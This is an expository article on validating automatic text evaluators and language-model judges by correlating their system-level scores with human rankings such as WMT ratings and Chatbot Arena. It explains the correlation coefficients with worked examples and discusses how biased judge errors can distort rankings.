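# Validating automatic evaluators of open-ended text by system-level correlation with human ratings

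## Why automatic evaluators are checked against human rankings of systems

An automatic evaluator scores machine-written text without a person reading it. Researchers use them on translations, summaries, chatbot answers and other text that has no single right form. The oldest evaluators count the words that a text shares with a human-written version, while many newer ones are language models that grade the text. Either kind is useful only if its scores track what human readers think. Researchers often test this with a *system-level correlation*. They average the evaluator's scores and the human ratings separately for each of several text-generating programs, then measure how closely the two sets of averages move together. A value near 1 means that the programs people like best also score highest.

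A multiple-choice test doesn't need to be checked against human rankings because it has an answer key, which open-ended requests lack. For example, *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real user's request for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with facts, figures and references to ancient India. Many different essays would satisfy this request, and a poor essay may use many of the same words as a good one. People can tell good essays from poor ones, but human evaluation is slow and costs money. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team developing a model cannot run a human evaluation on every new version, such as each time it tries a different training setting. The team needs a cheaper substitute and some reason to trust it.

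### The basic terms

Suppose a town council wants a plain-language summary of each of its meetings and has five programs to choose from. Each program, with its model and settings, is a *system*. Staff run all five on the minutes of the same 100 meetings, which form the *input set*. An *instance* is one summary of one meeting, or a pair of summaries of the same meeting if the task is to say which is better. Three residents grade each of the 500 summaries, which takes 1,500 readings. Ordering the programs by average grade gives the *human reference ranking*.

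The council then tries an *evaluator*, which might count the words each summary shares with one written by the town clerk. The evaluator could instead be a *judge*, which is a language model or a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to output a score). If the evaluator's average scores rank the five programs in much the same order as the residents' average ratings, the system-level correlation is high.

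The council eventually wants to stop asking the residents. When a sixth program comes on the market, staff would run it on the same minutes and use the evaluator's average score. Their only reason to trust that score would be how well the evaluator agreed with the residents on the first five programs.

### Why compare whole systems

The council could instead have checked how often its evaluator agrees with residents about individual summaries. This test, called *instance-level agreement*, doesn't measure how well an evaluator compares systems, and most users of evaluators want to compare systems, for example to find out whether a new model beats an old one. Xu and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on human choices between answers) report results from one automatic evaluator, AlpacaEval, and none from human raters. Those papers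 report one score per system.

Older evaluators are also poorly suited to scoring single sentences. BLEU, the best-known metric for machine translation, measures what share of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Its standard version takes the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a good sentence that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero. Counts pooled over hundreds of sentences give a usable score. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) justifies system-level analysis on the grounds that BLEU and the related metrics METEOR and TER were designed to assess whole systems. She cites Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz, who in 2009 declined to compute correlations on individual texts because such metrics "are not intended to be meaningful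 for individual sentences".

Averaging also reduces random error in the human ratings. Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, but if their errors are independent, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that annotators at the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) typically supplied 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where enough annotators were available. With 1,600 independent ratings, the average has one fortieth of the random error of a single rating. Averaging does not reduce an error that all ratings of a system share, such as one caused by raters' preference for long answers when one system writes longer answers than the others.

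Another reason is that human scores for systems already exist. Translation contests have to rate their entrants anyway, and public leaderboards publish a score for every model they list, so developers of an evaluator can use either ranking without paying raters. With a leaderboard, they can do little more than compare systems. Its voters read answers to their own prompts, while the evaluator scores the same systems' answers to a separate set of inputs, so no text has both a human and an automatic score.

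### From BLEU to chatbot benchmarks

Developers have checked automatic metrics against human ratings at the system level since BLEU in 2002. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces how the developers of each well-known metric first validated it. It reports that BLEU's developers used a system-level Pearson correlation on Chinese–English translation. In 2004, the developers of ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures for summaries, used system-level correlations on data from the 2001–2003 Document Understanding Conferences.

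Since 2007, WMT has run a yearly contest for metrics alongside its contest for translation systems, ranking the metrics by their correlation with human judgments of the translation entries. The organisers first used Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on rank order. Many translation systems were close to tied, however, and a metric's score dropped sharply if it swapped two near-equals. In 2014 the organisers changed to Pearson's coefficient, which takes the size of the differences into account. The number of systems has stayed small, typically 10 to 15 for each language pair. Mathur and colleagues add that some other metric had beaten BLEU in every edition of the contest, yet researchers went on using BLEU as their standard.

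Elsewhere in text generation, the shared challenges of the 2000s also reported system-level correlations. Shimorina notes that researchers with only one or a few systems used sentence-level correlations instead, since a correlation across two or three systems is meaningless. Not every later metric was validated at the system level. According to the survey by Oliva and colleagues, BERTScore (2020), which compares texts by their numerical representations in a language model, was validated on both systems and single segments, while the judge model Prometheus (2023) was validated only on segments.

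The chatbot benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 revived the system-level check with a new human reference, the public ranking Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval, WildBench and Arena-Hard each use a language-model judge on a fixed set of prompts, and all three were defended by their correlation with that ranking.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it filters out conversations in which a model's name or maker comes up. It asks for a comparison because it could not hold thousands of strangers to one grading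 scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses that the platform, not the visitor, picks the two models, and that it changes each model's chance of appearing as models are added and retired. Chiang and colleagues steered votes towards pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain.

A Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one score per system. It gives each system *i* a strength *s<sub>i</sub>* such that

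P(*i* beats *j*) = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>).

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a system whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73% of votes. The site fits the strengths that best predict the recorded votes, and it gives less weight to each vote on a pair it shows often, so that these pairs do not dominate. Because every system is compared with many others, the model can rank two systems that have never been compared directly. An earlier version of the site reported Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, and some papers still call the newer scores Elo.

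The site began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes. The site is now called Arena and sells an evaluation service. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the service had annualized revenue of 100 million dollars.

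Votes on this scale make a convenient reference, but a developer cannot wait for them after each training run. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) reports that evaluating a model takes more than 10,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, compared with 500 prompts and about $20 on the paper's own benchmark, Arena-Hard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) describes AlpacaEval as a low-cost approximation of Chatbot Arena. It calls Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because voters may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

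### The headline correlations

Xu and colleagues quote the correlations with Chatbot Arena that were used to support the three benchmarks: 0.98 for AlpacaEval, 0.95 for WildBench and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. The first is a Spearman coefficient and the other two are Pearson coefficients, and the three were also calculated in quite different ways.

AlpacaEval gives every system the same 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed *anchor model*, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested system's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the system's *win rate*. Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Across the 38 systems that also appeared on Chatbot Arena, this correction raised the Spearman correlation between win rates and Arena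 scores from 0.94 to 0.98. They chose Spearman's coefficient because win rates do not rise linearly with Arena scores.

WildBench has 1,024 tasks from real conversations. GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist written for that task. The rescaled average of these grades is the WB-Score, and the 0.95 correlation is for this score. A companion measure, WB-Reward, uses comparisons with three anchor models and reached 0.98. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding prompts, which a language model helped select from 200,000 written by Chatbot Arena users. Its judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer twice with one from an older GPT-4, swapping their order the second time.

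Lin and colleagues computed the 0.91 for Arena-Hard in the WildBench paper, where Arena-Hard was a competitor. Li and colleagues, who developed Arena-Hard, reported a Spearman correlation of 0.93 over 20 systems and a Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems are in the right order, of 0.80. When they adjusted both the human votes and the judge's verdicts for length and formatting, the Spearman correlation was 0.99.

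Lin and colleagues also tested all three benchmarks on the same systems against the same human reference, the Chatbot Arena ranking for difficult English prompts of 20 May 2024. Fourteen systems had scores on all three benchmarks and in the human ranking. The main results use only the top six because, they argue, future models will compete with the best current ones.

| Evaluator | Pearson, top 6 systems | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
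|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (WB-Score) | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |

A different benchmark has the highest correlation in each column: WB-Score among the top six systems, AlpacaEval over all 14 by Pearson's coefficient, and Arena-Hard over the same 14 by Spearman's. AlpacaEval's correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.92 with the same coefficient when it is computed on fewer systems and against a ranking restricted to hard prompts. All nine values are high, so they support the claim that these judges broadly reproduce the order on Chatbot Arena, but they do not justify ranking the three benchmarks by their published figures.

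### How common judges have become

*Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, January 2026) surveyed 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models read each paper and answered, among other questions, whether it used a language model as a judge and whether it used human raters. The models classified, by majority vote, 8,665 papers as work on text generation. Yang and colleagues excluded tasks such as code generation and kept the 30 most frequent remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers to analyse. People also read a sample of 110 papers, and the models' final answers about the use of judges matched theirs 95% of the time.

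Judges spread quickly but unevenly from 2023 onwards. In 2025, more than 40% of dialogue papers used one. Only 31 machine translation papers used one, most of them in 2025, and 87% of translation papers still reported BLEU.

Checks against human ratings have not kept up with the use of automatic judges. Of the 3,334 papers Yang and colleagues covered, many used no judge at all, and 433 used both a judge and human raters. Researchers compared the two sets of scores in only 254 of those 433, leaving about four in ten with no comparison. Researchers who use a judge without human raters depend entirely on someone else's validation. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, that validation is a correlation over 38 systems, nearly all of which newer models have since replaced.

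## From single ratings to a correlation coefficient

Every system-level correlation starts from a table of scores. In the council's case, the table has five rows, one for each summarising program, and 100 columns, one for each meeting. The evaluator fills all 500 cells, and the residents' grades fill a second table of the same shape. Correlating the two requires first reducing each table to one number per program.

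### Scores or comparisons

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, distinguish pointwise judging, in which the judge scores a single output, from pairwise judging, in which it picks the better of two outputs for the same input. Pairwise judging takes more work. Five programs form ten pairs, so 100 meetings give 1,000 comparisons. Language models also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 2,000. Developers often save effort by comparing every system only with one anchor model, which here would take 500 comparisons, or 1,000 in both orders.

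### One number per system

Pointwise scores usually become a mean. If *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of system *i* on input *j*, and there are *M* inputs, the system's score is

*x̄<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>*.

The median is an alternative that ignores rare failures. A program that scores 80, 80, 80, 80 and 10 has a mean of 66 and a median of 80. A program that scores 75 every time has a mean and median of 75, so it ranks above the first program by mean but below it by median. BLEU pools n-gram counts across all the outputs instead of taking the mean or median of individual scores.

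Pairwise verdicts can be converted into a win rate, the share of a system's comparisons that it wins. This is fair if all systems face the same opponents. On Chatbot Arena they do not, so a system that mostly met weak opponents would have an inflated win rate. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a strength *s* and setting the logarithm of the odds that system *i* beats system *j* equal to *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose system A wins 75% of its comparisons with B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C equally often, the model puts A about 2.2 above C and predicts that A would win 90% of comparisons with C.

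*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that fitting the strengths to recorded votes is a logistic regression. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single scale can describe all the systems, so no set of strengths could reproduce votes that favored A over B, B over C and C over A. When every pair of systems meets equally often, the strengths and win rates give the same order. Gao, Liu and colleagues left out online Elo ratings, which change after each comparison, because the ranking depends on the order of the comparisons.

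Human ratings are also reduced to one score per system, but raters differ in strictness. At WMT in 2019, annotators rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100. According to Mathur and colleagues, the organisers discarded poor-quality annotations, standardised each annotator's scores to allow for different uses of the scale, and averaged the results for each system. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, took a plain average instead. They gave each annotator the same number of sentences from every system, so a strict annotator lowered all the systems' averages alike.

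### The coefficients, with one example

Suppose the council ends up with these averages, invented for illustration:

| Program | Residents' mean | Evaluator's mean | Residents' rank | Evaluator's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 68 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 66 | 61 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 64 | 63 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's *r* measures how close the points come to a straight line when the evaluator's means are plotted against the human means. With *H<sub>i</sub>* for the human mean of system *i*, *E<sub>i</sub>* for the evaluator's mean, and *H̄* and *Ē* for the averages over all systems,

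*r* = Σ(*H<sub>i</sub>* − *H̄*)(*E<sub>i</sub>* − *Ē*) / √[Σ(*H<sub>i</sub>* − *H̄*)² · Σ(*E<sub>i</sub>* − *Ē*)²].

The residents' average is 59.6 and the evaluator's is 53.2. Program E lies 29.6 below the first and 33.2 below the second, and the product of these differences is about 983. The products for the other four programs total only 238, so E supplies four fifths of the numerator. The numerator is about 1,220, the denominator is 1,242, and *r* is about 0.98. The other programs' products are positive only because E lowers both averages so far that A to D all lie above them. Without E, *r* would be −0.8.

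Spearman's *rho* is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. If there are no ties and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between system *i*'s two ranks among *N* systems, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d<sub>i</sub>*² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)].

The evaluator ranks A three places too low and D three places too high, and ranks the others correctly. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. Because ρ uses only ranks, program E's huge deficit now affects the result only by putting E last.

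Kendall's *tau* uses pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if the evaluator and the humans put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*N*(*N* − 1)/2].

Five programs make ten pairs. The evaluator correctly places E below each of the other four. Of the remaining six pairs, it orders only B and C correctly. That makes five concordant and five discordant pairs, so τ = 0.

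Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 5 out of 10, or 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, show that it carries the same information as tau. Write *P* for the number of pairs. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so *D* = *P* − *C* and

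τ = (*C* − *D*)/*P* = (2*C* − *P*)/*P* = 2 × (pairwise accuracy) − 1.

The tau of 0.80 that Arena-Hard's developers reported therefore means that about 90% of system pairs were in the right order.

The evaluator identifies the one bad program very well, and Pearson's coefficient reflects this. But the council can't use it to choose the best program, because it gives its highest score to D, which residents rank fourth.

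A constant difference between the two sets of scores does not affect any of the four measures. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if one rater is consistently harsher. If the evaluator scored every program 20 points lower, all four results would stay the same.

Pearson's coefficient can also be low when an evaluator ranks the systems perfectly. If humans score four systems 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an evaluator gives them 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, rho and tau are both 1, but *r* is only 0.82. AlpacaEval's developers chose Spearman's coefficient because they had a milder version of this problem. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, advise reporting Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients when linearity and correct order both matter.

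Exact ties complicate the rank measures. For Spearman's coefficient, tied systems usually share the average of the ranks they occupy. For Kendall's, the common version is

τ<sub>b</sub> = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D* + *T<sub>h</sub>*)(*C* + *D* + *T<sub>e</sub>*)],

where *T<sub>h</sub>* counts pairs tied only in the human scores and *T<sub>e</sub>* pairs tied only in the evaluator's. The simple relation with pairwise accuracy then no longer holds. This seldom matters for whole systems, because averages over hundreds of outputs are almost never identical.

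### Why WMT left Spearman, and then Pearson

Near-ties are much more common than exact ties, and they were the reason for WMT's move to Pearson's coefficient in 2014. In *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2014) argued that the penalty for swapping two systems should reflect how hard they were to separate. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers Spearman's coefficient by the same amount whether they are a tenth of a point or 20 points apart. Pearson's coefficient falls only slightly when they are a tenth of a point apart, if the other systems are well spread out. Pearson's coefficient also penalises a curved relationship, but Macháček and Bojar expected the relationship to be almost linear over the narrow range of quality among the entries.

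Macháček and Bojar's own results show a limit to this remedy. For translation from English into German, BLEU's Pearson correlation across 18 systems of similar quality was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.95 over the other four directions out of English. When all the systems are close in quality, the swaps are no longer small relative to the overall spread. Macháček and Bojar attributed the low correlation to the large number of similar systems and left German out of the average.

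In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, Wei (2019) lists further reasons for WMT's preference. One is that researchers can use a standard test, the Williams test, to check whether two metrics' Pearson correlations with the same human scores differ significantly.

The organisers changed again in 2021, to pairwise accuracy, partly because a few systems of very different quality could dominate Pearson's coefficient, as program E does above. Kocmi and colleagues, who had proposed the measure that year, argued that people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. They also chose it because they could not put all their score differences on one scale. Their 4,380 systems came from many small human evaluations of two to four systems each, in 232 translation directions, and some metrics' scores covered different ranges in different languages. They could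 still count how often a metric and the annotators ranked a pair of systems in the same order. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, agreed with annotators on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs, and BLEU on 74.6%. On the 1,717 pairs for which the annotators' preference was statistically significant, the figures were 96.5% and 88.2%. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) also recommends pairwise accuracy, with Kendall's tau as an acceptable equivalent.

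Thompson and colleagues objected that pairwise accuracy brought back the old problem with near-ties. It is also coarse. Five systems allow only 11 possible values, and in WMT's 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics shared 11 distinct scores. Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, takes into account how confident each side is. For each pair of systems, they shuffle outputs between the two at random many times and record how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. This share, the *p*-value, is near 0 if system *i* is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are level. The pair's credit is

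1 − |*p*<sub>human</sub> − *p*<sub>evaluator</sub>|,

and the measure is the average credit over all pairs. If the human *p*-value is 0.45 and the evaluator's is 0.55, they prefer different systems, but neither preference is firm. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives no credit for this pair, whereas the soft version gives 0.9.

WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 and kept it in 2025. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that Pearson's coefficient separates metrics better. They compared 31 metrics (465 pairs) on the 2022 English–German data. The difference was significant in 355 pairs with Pearson's coefficient, 306 with soft pairwise accuracy, 284 with Spearman's and 196 with Kendall's. The first three ranked in the same order in all six datasets. They also regard soft pairwise accuracy as a heuristic, because a *p*-value does not measure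 the size of a difference.

### Other ways of grouping the scores

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to correlate an evaluator's scores with human scores, one of which is to average each system's scores first. In the paper's notation, *x<sub>ij</sub>* is again the evaluator's score, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the human score for the same output, and *c* is any of the coefficients above.

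- **Global:** correlate all *N* × *M* outputs at once, *c*({*x<sub>ij</sub>*}, {*z<sub>ij</sub>*}).
- **Input level:** for each input, correlate the scores of the *N* systems' outputs, then average the *M* coefficients.
- **Item level:** for each system, correlate the scores of its *M* outputs, then average the *N* coefficients.
- **System level:** correlate the *N* pairs of averages, *c*({*x̄<sub>i</sub>*}, {*z̄<sub>i</sub>*}).

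For the council, a global coefficient would use 500 points, and an input-level coefficient would average 100 correlations of five points each. Suppose long meetings are hard to summarise, so residents give low grades to all summaries of them. An evaluator that marked down every summary of a long meeting could then reach a respectable global correlation without distinguishing between any of the programs. The input-level measure removes this effect because it compares only summaries of the same meeting. The item-level measure shows whether the evaluator can tell a program's good summaries from its bad ones, and is unaffected by differences between programs.

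The names vary confusingly between papers. Deutsch and colleagues use "item" for an input, and *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses another set of terms.

| What goes into the coefficient | Gao, Hu and colleagues | Deutsch and colleagues | *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs at once | Global | No grouping | Summary level |
| Outputs for one input, then averaged | Input level | Group by item | Sample level |
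| Outputs of one system, then averaged | Item level | Group by system | – |
| System averages | System level | System level | System level |

Ties hardly matter for system averages, but they matter a great deal in the other groupings. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. A judge built on GPT-4 gave equal scores to about 70% of the pairs. The usual versions of tau give no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six texts that humans score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which misjudges one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which misses all six ties. Their τ<sub>b</sub> values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77, but their accuracies are 93% and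 60% if correct ties count as correct answers.

Macháček and Bojar considered rewarding correct ties in 2014 but decided against it, since an evaluator that gave every text the same score would then earn credit for every human tie. On the English–German data, such an evaluator would be right 53% of the time. Leaving ties out can also be exploited, because if an evaluator gives all outputs for an input the same score, the correlation for that input is undefined, and in practice researchers drop the input from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a leading metric, Metric-X, into a few broad bands, its input-level correlation rose sharply because many of the difficult inputs dropped out.

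### Which measure separates evaluators best

Gao, Hu and colleagues combined each of the four groupings with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to get 12 measures. They applied these measures to 32 evaluators, 18 of them language-model judges, on 30 sets of human ratings covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. On the summarisation data, no two measures ranked the evaluators identically, and the rankings differed more between groupings than between coefficients.

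They then tested how well each measure distinguishes between evaluators. For every pair of evaluators, they randomly swapped the two evaluators' scores on individual outputs, repeated this 1,000 times, and recorded how often the gap between the evaluators' correlations was larger than the real gap. A low proportion, averaged over all pairs, means the measure separates evaluators clearly. They also split the inputs into random halves, ranked the evaluators on each half, and correlated the two rankings with Kendall's tau. A high tau means the ranking is stable.

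| Grouping | Average *p*-value (lower is better): Pearson / Spearman / Kendall | Stability (higher is better): Pearson / Spearman / Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107 / 0.118 / 0.125 | 0.774 / 0.770 / 0.753 |
| Input level | 0.128 / 0.150 / 0.149 | 0.768 / 0.738 / 0.739 |
| Item level | 0.168 / 0.180 / 0.192 | 0.653 / 0.643 / 0.618 |
| System level | 0.136 / 0.339 / 0.381 | 0.698 / 0.485 / 0.486 |

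Global Pearson came first on both tests, and Gao, Hu and colleagues conclude that it has the best overall capability. They place system-level grouping last, but their table shows that the rank coefficients are responsible, since system-level Pearson did better than every item-level measure on both tests. The small number of systems probably explains much of the gap. Twenty of the 30 sets had only five or six systems, so Kendall's tau across system averages could take at most 16 values without ties, and many evaluators must have received the same value.

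In a further test, they averaged between one and ten answers from each judge, with more answers giving finer scores. They expected correlations with humans to rise as the scores became finer, and most did. System-level and Kendall measures hardly changed, which they count as a weakness. The result is less surprising for system-level measures, because averaging over a whole input set already smooths out coarse scores.

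A measure may distinguish evaluators reliably but on the wrong ability. Global correlation partly reflects whether an evaluator recognises difficult inputs, which doesn't help a council choose between programs. Gao, Hu and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the purpose, citing work by Stefano Perrella and colleagues which suggests that both global and system-level grouping can be unfair to some translation metrics. For ranking systems, Gao and Hu's results support collecting more systems and reporting Pearson's coefficient beside a rank measure, rather than replacing the system-level check with a global one.

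## Ranking systems compared with judging single outputs

A judge that often picks the worse of two answers can still rank systems correctly, because averaging over an input set cancels errors that fall evenly on all systems. Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one system over another, however many outputs are included, so even a judge that nearly always picks the better answer can rank systems wrongly.

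### A worked example

Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's in 55% of comparisons. One judge agrees with them 60% of the time and makes its errors at random. Another agrees with them 90% of the time, but every error it makes favours B. Out of 1,000 comparisons, A deserves to win 550. On average the two judges would give these results:

| | 60% accurate, random errors | 90% accurate, all errors favour B |
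|---|---|---|
| A's wins wrongly given to B | 220 | 100 |
| B's wins wrongly given to A | 180 | 0 |
| Wins reported for A | 510 | 450 |

The first judge makes four times as many errors as the second, yet it gets the order right. Its errors cost A slightly more wins than they cost B, because A has more wins to lose, so they shrink A's lead without reversing it. If A's true win rate is *w*, and the judge is right with probability *a* whichever answer is better, the expected win rate is

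*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) = ½ + (2*a* − 1)(*w* − ½).

With *a* = 0.6, the factor 2*a* − 1 is 0.2, and A's margin over an even split falls from five points to one. A stays ahead on average as long as *a* is above one half.

A smaller margin takes more comparisons to detect. With 1,000 comparisons, the first judge would put A ahead only about 74% of the time. For a 95% chance, the one-point margin must equal 1.645 standard errors, which requires

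*n* = 1.645² × 0.51 × 0.49 / 0.01² ≈ 6,800

comparisons. A judge that made no errors would need about 270.

With more comparisons, the second judge becomes more likely to rank B above A, which is wrong. With 1,000, it does so 99.9% of the time. If a judge wrongly gives a share *e<sub>A</sub>* of all comparisons to A and a share *e<sub>B</sub>* to B, its instance-level accuracy is 1 − (*e<sub>A</sub>* + *e<sub>B</sub>*), and the win rate it reports for A is *w* + *e<sub>A</sub>* − *e<sub>B</sub>*. Accuracy therefore falls with the sum of the two error rates, while the win rate that determines the ranking is shifted only by their difference.

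### How unevenly errors can fall

High agreement with people limits how far a judge can distort a ranking, but the limit is loose. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives it for verdicts with two possible values, such as right or wrong. If the judge's verdicts match the true ones on a share *r* of a system's outputs, the system's score can be up to 1 − *r* too high or too low. Because one system's score may be too high while another's is too low, the judge is guaranteed to order two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, judges agreed with experts about 85% of the time, which gives a threshold of about 30 percentage points. To guarantee the order of two systems two points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

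Real judges may not come near this worst case, but Dorner and colleagues describe a plausible way to reach it, which is to use a judge weaker than the systems it grades. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. System X is right on those 80 and 5 others, and system Y is right on those 80 and 15 others, so their true scores are 85 and 95. X agrees with the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, so the judge gives it 95. Y shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it gets 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses in this way if every system is right wherever the judge is right.

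They also tried a less extreme case on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. They graded ten leading models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, instead of the real key. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one, though it was not a full reversal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same mechanism on HELM, another collection of benchmarks. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models. Some judges also inflated the scores of models from their own provider.

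Both studies needed questions with an answer key to identify wrong verdicts. The effect may be weaker for essays, which have no single wrong answer for the judge and system to share, but a judge can still miss a factual error that a system makes.

For open-ended text, researchers have to estimate the errors from human ratings. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* does this for older metrics, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016–2019 contests. By repeatedly resampling the ratings and outputs, it splits each metric's disagreement with humans into noise in the human ratings, chance variation in the metric's scores, and bias, which is the share of pairs that the metric would still put in the wrong order with unlimited text. BLEU disagreed with the human ratings on 14.1% of pairs, and bias accounted for 12.7 of those points. For ROUGE, on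 136 pairs of summarisation systems, bias accounted for 29.4 of 29.6 points. Translating or summarising more texts would therefore have removed very few of these errors. The method assumes that human ratings are right on average, so it would also count consistent errors by the human raters as metric bias.

Adding judges helps less than it might seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a set of ten. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

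*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones, which here is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only as long as the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) likewise reports that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. The same paper cites a more reassuring result by Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreements in text ranking are concentrated on pairs with small differences in quality. Errors of that kind lower a judge's accuracy on single pairs but do less damage to a ranking.

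### What happens when researchers test both levels

System-level and text-level correlations gave different results well before language models served as judges. Shimorina tested BLEU, METEOR and TER on nine systems that turn database entries into sentences. Raters scored each text for fluency, grammar and whether it conveyed the right meaning. Every metric correlated significantly with every human rating across about 2,000 individual texts, with coefficients of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When scores were averaged for each system, only METEOR correlated significantly with human ratings, and only with those for meaning. Shimorina points out that this is partly because significance is much harder to reach with nine data points than with 2,000.

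Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, ran a much larger test with language-model judges. They took the answers of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, about 32,000 answers in all, and scored them with 48 judge configurations. Eight of these were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models with four prompts each:

- give the answer a score from 0 to 100;
- grade it on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
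- say whether it is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- compare it with an anchor model's answer.

This produced 1.5 million scores. Gera and colleagues turned each judge's scores into rankings by mean, median, win rate and Bradley–Terry strength. They then calculated Kendall's tau between each ranking and the Chatbot Arena ranking for difficult English prompts, which included 59 of the 63 systems. These are the best results for some of the judge models:

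| Judge | Kind | Parameters | Best tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Language model | 72 billion | 0.83 |
| URM | Reward model | 8 billion | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | not public | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language model | 405 billion | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 8 billion | 0.80 |
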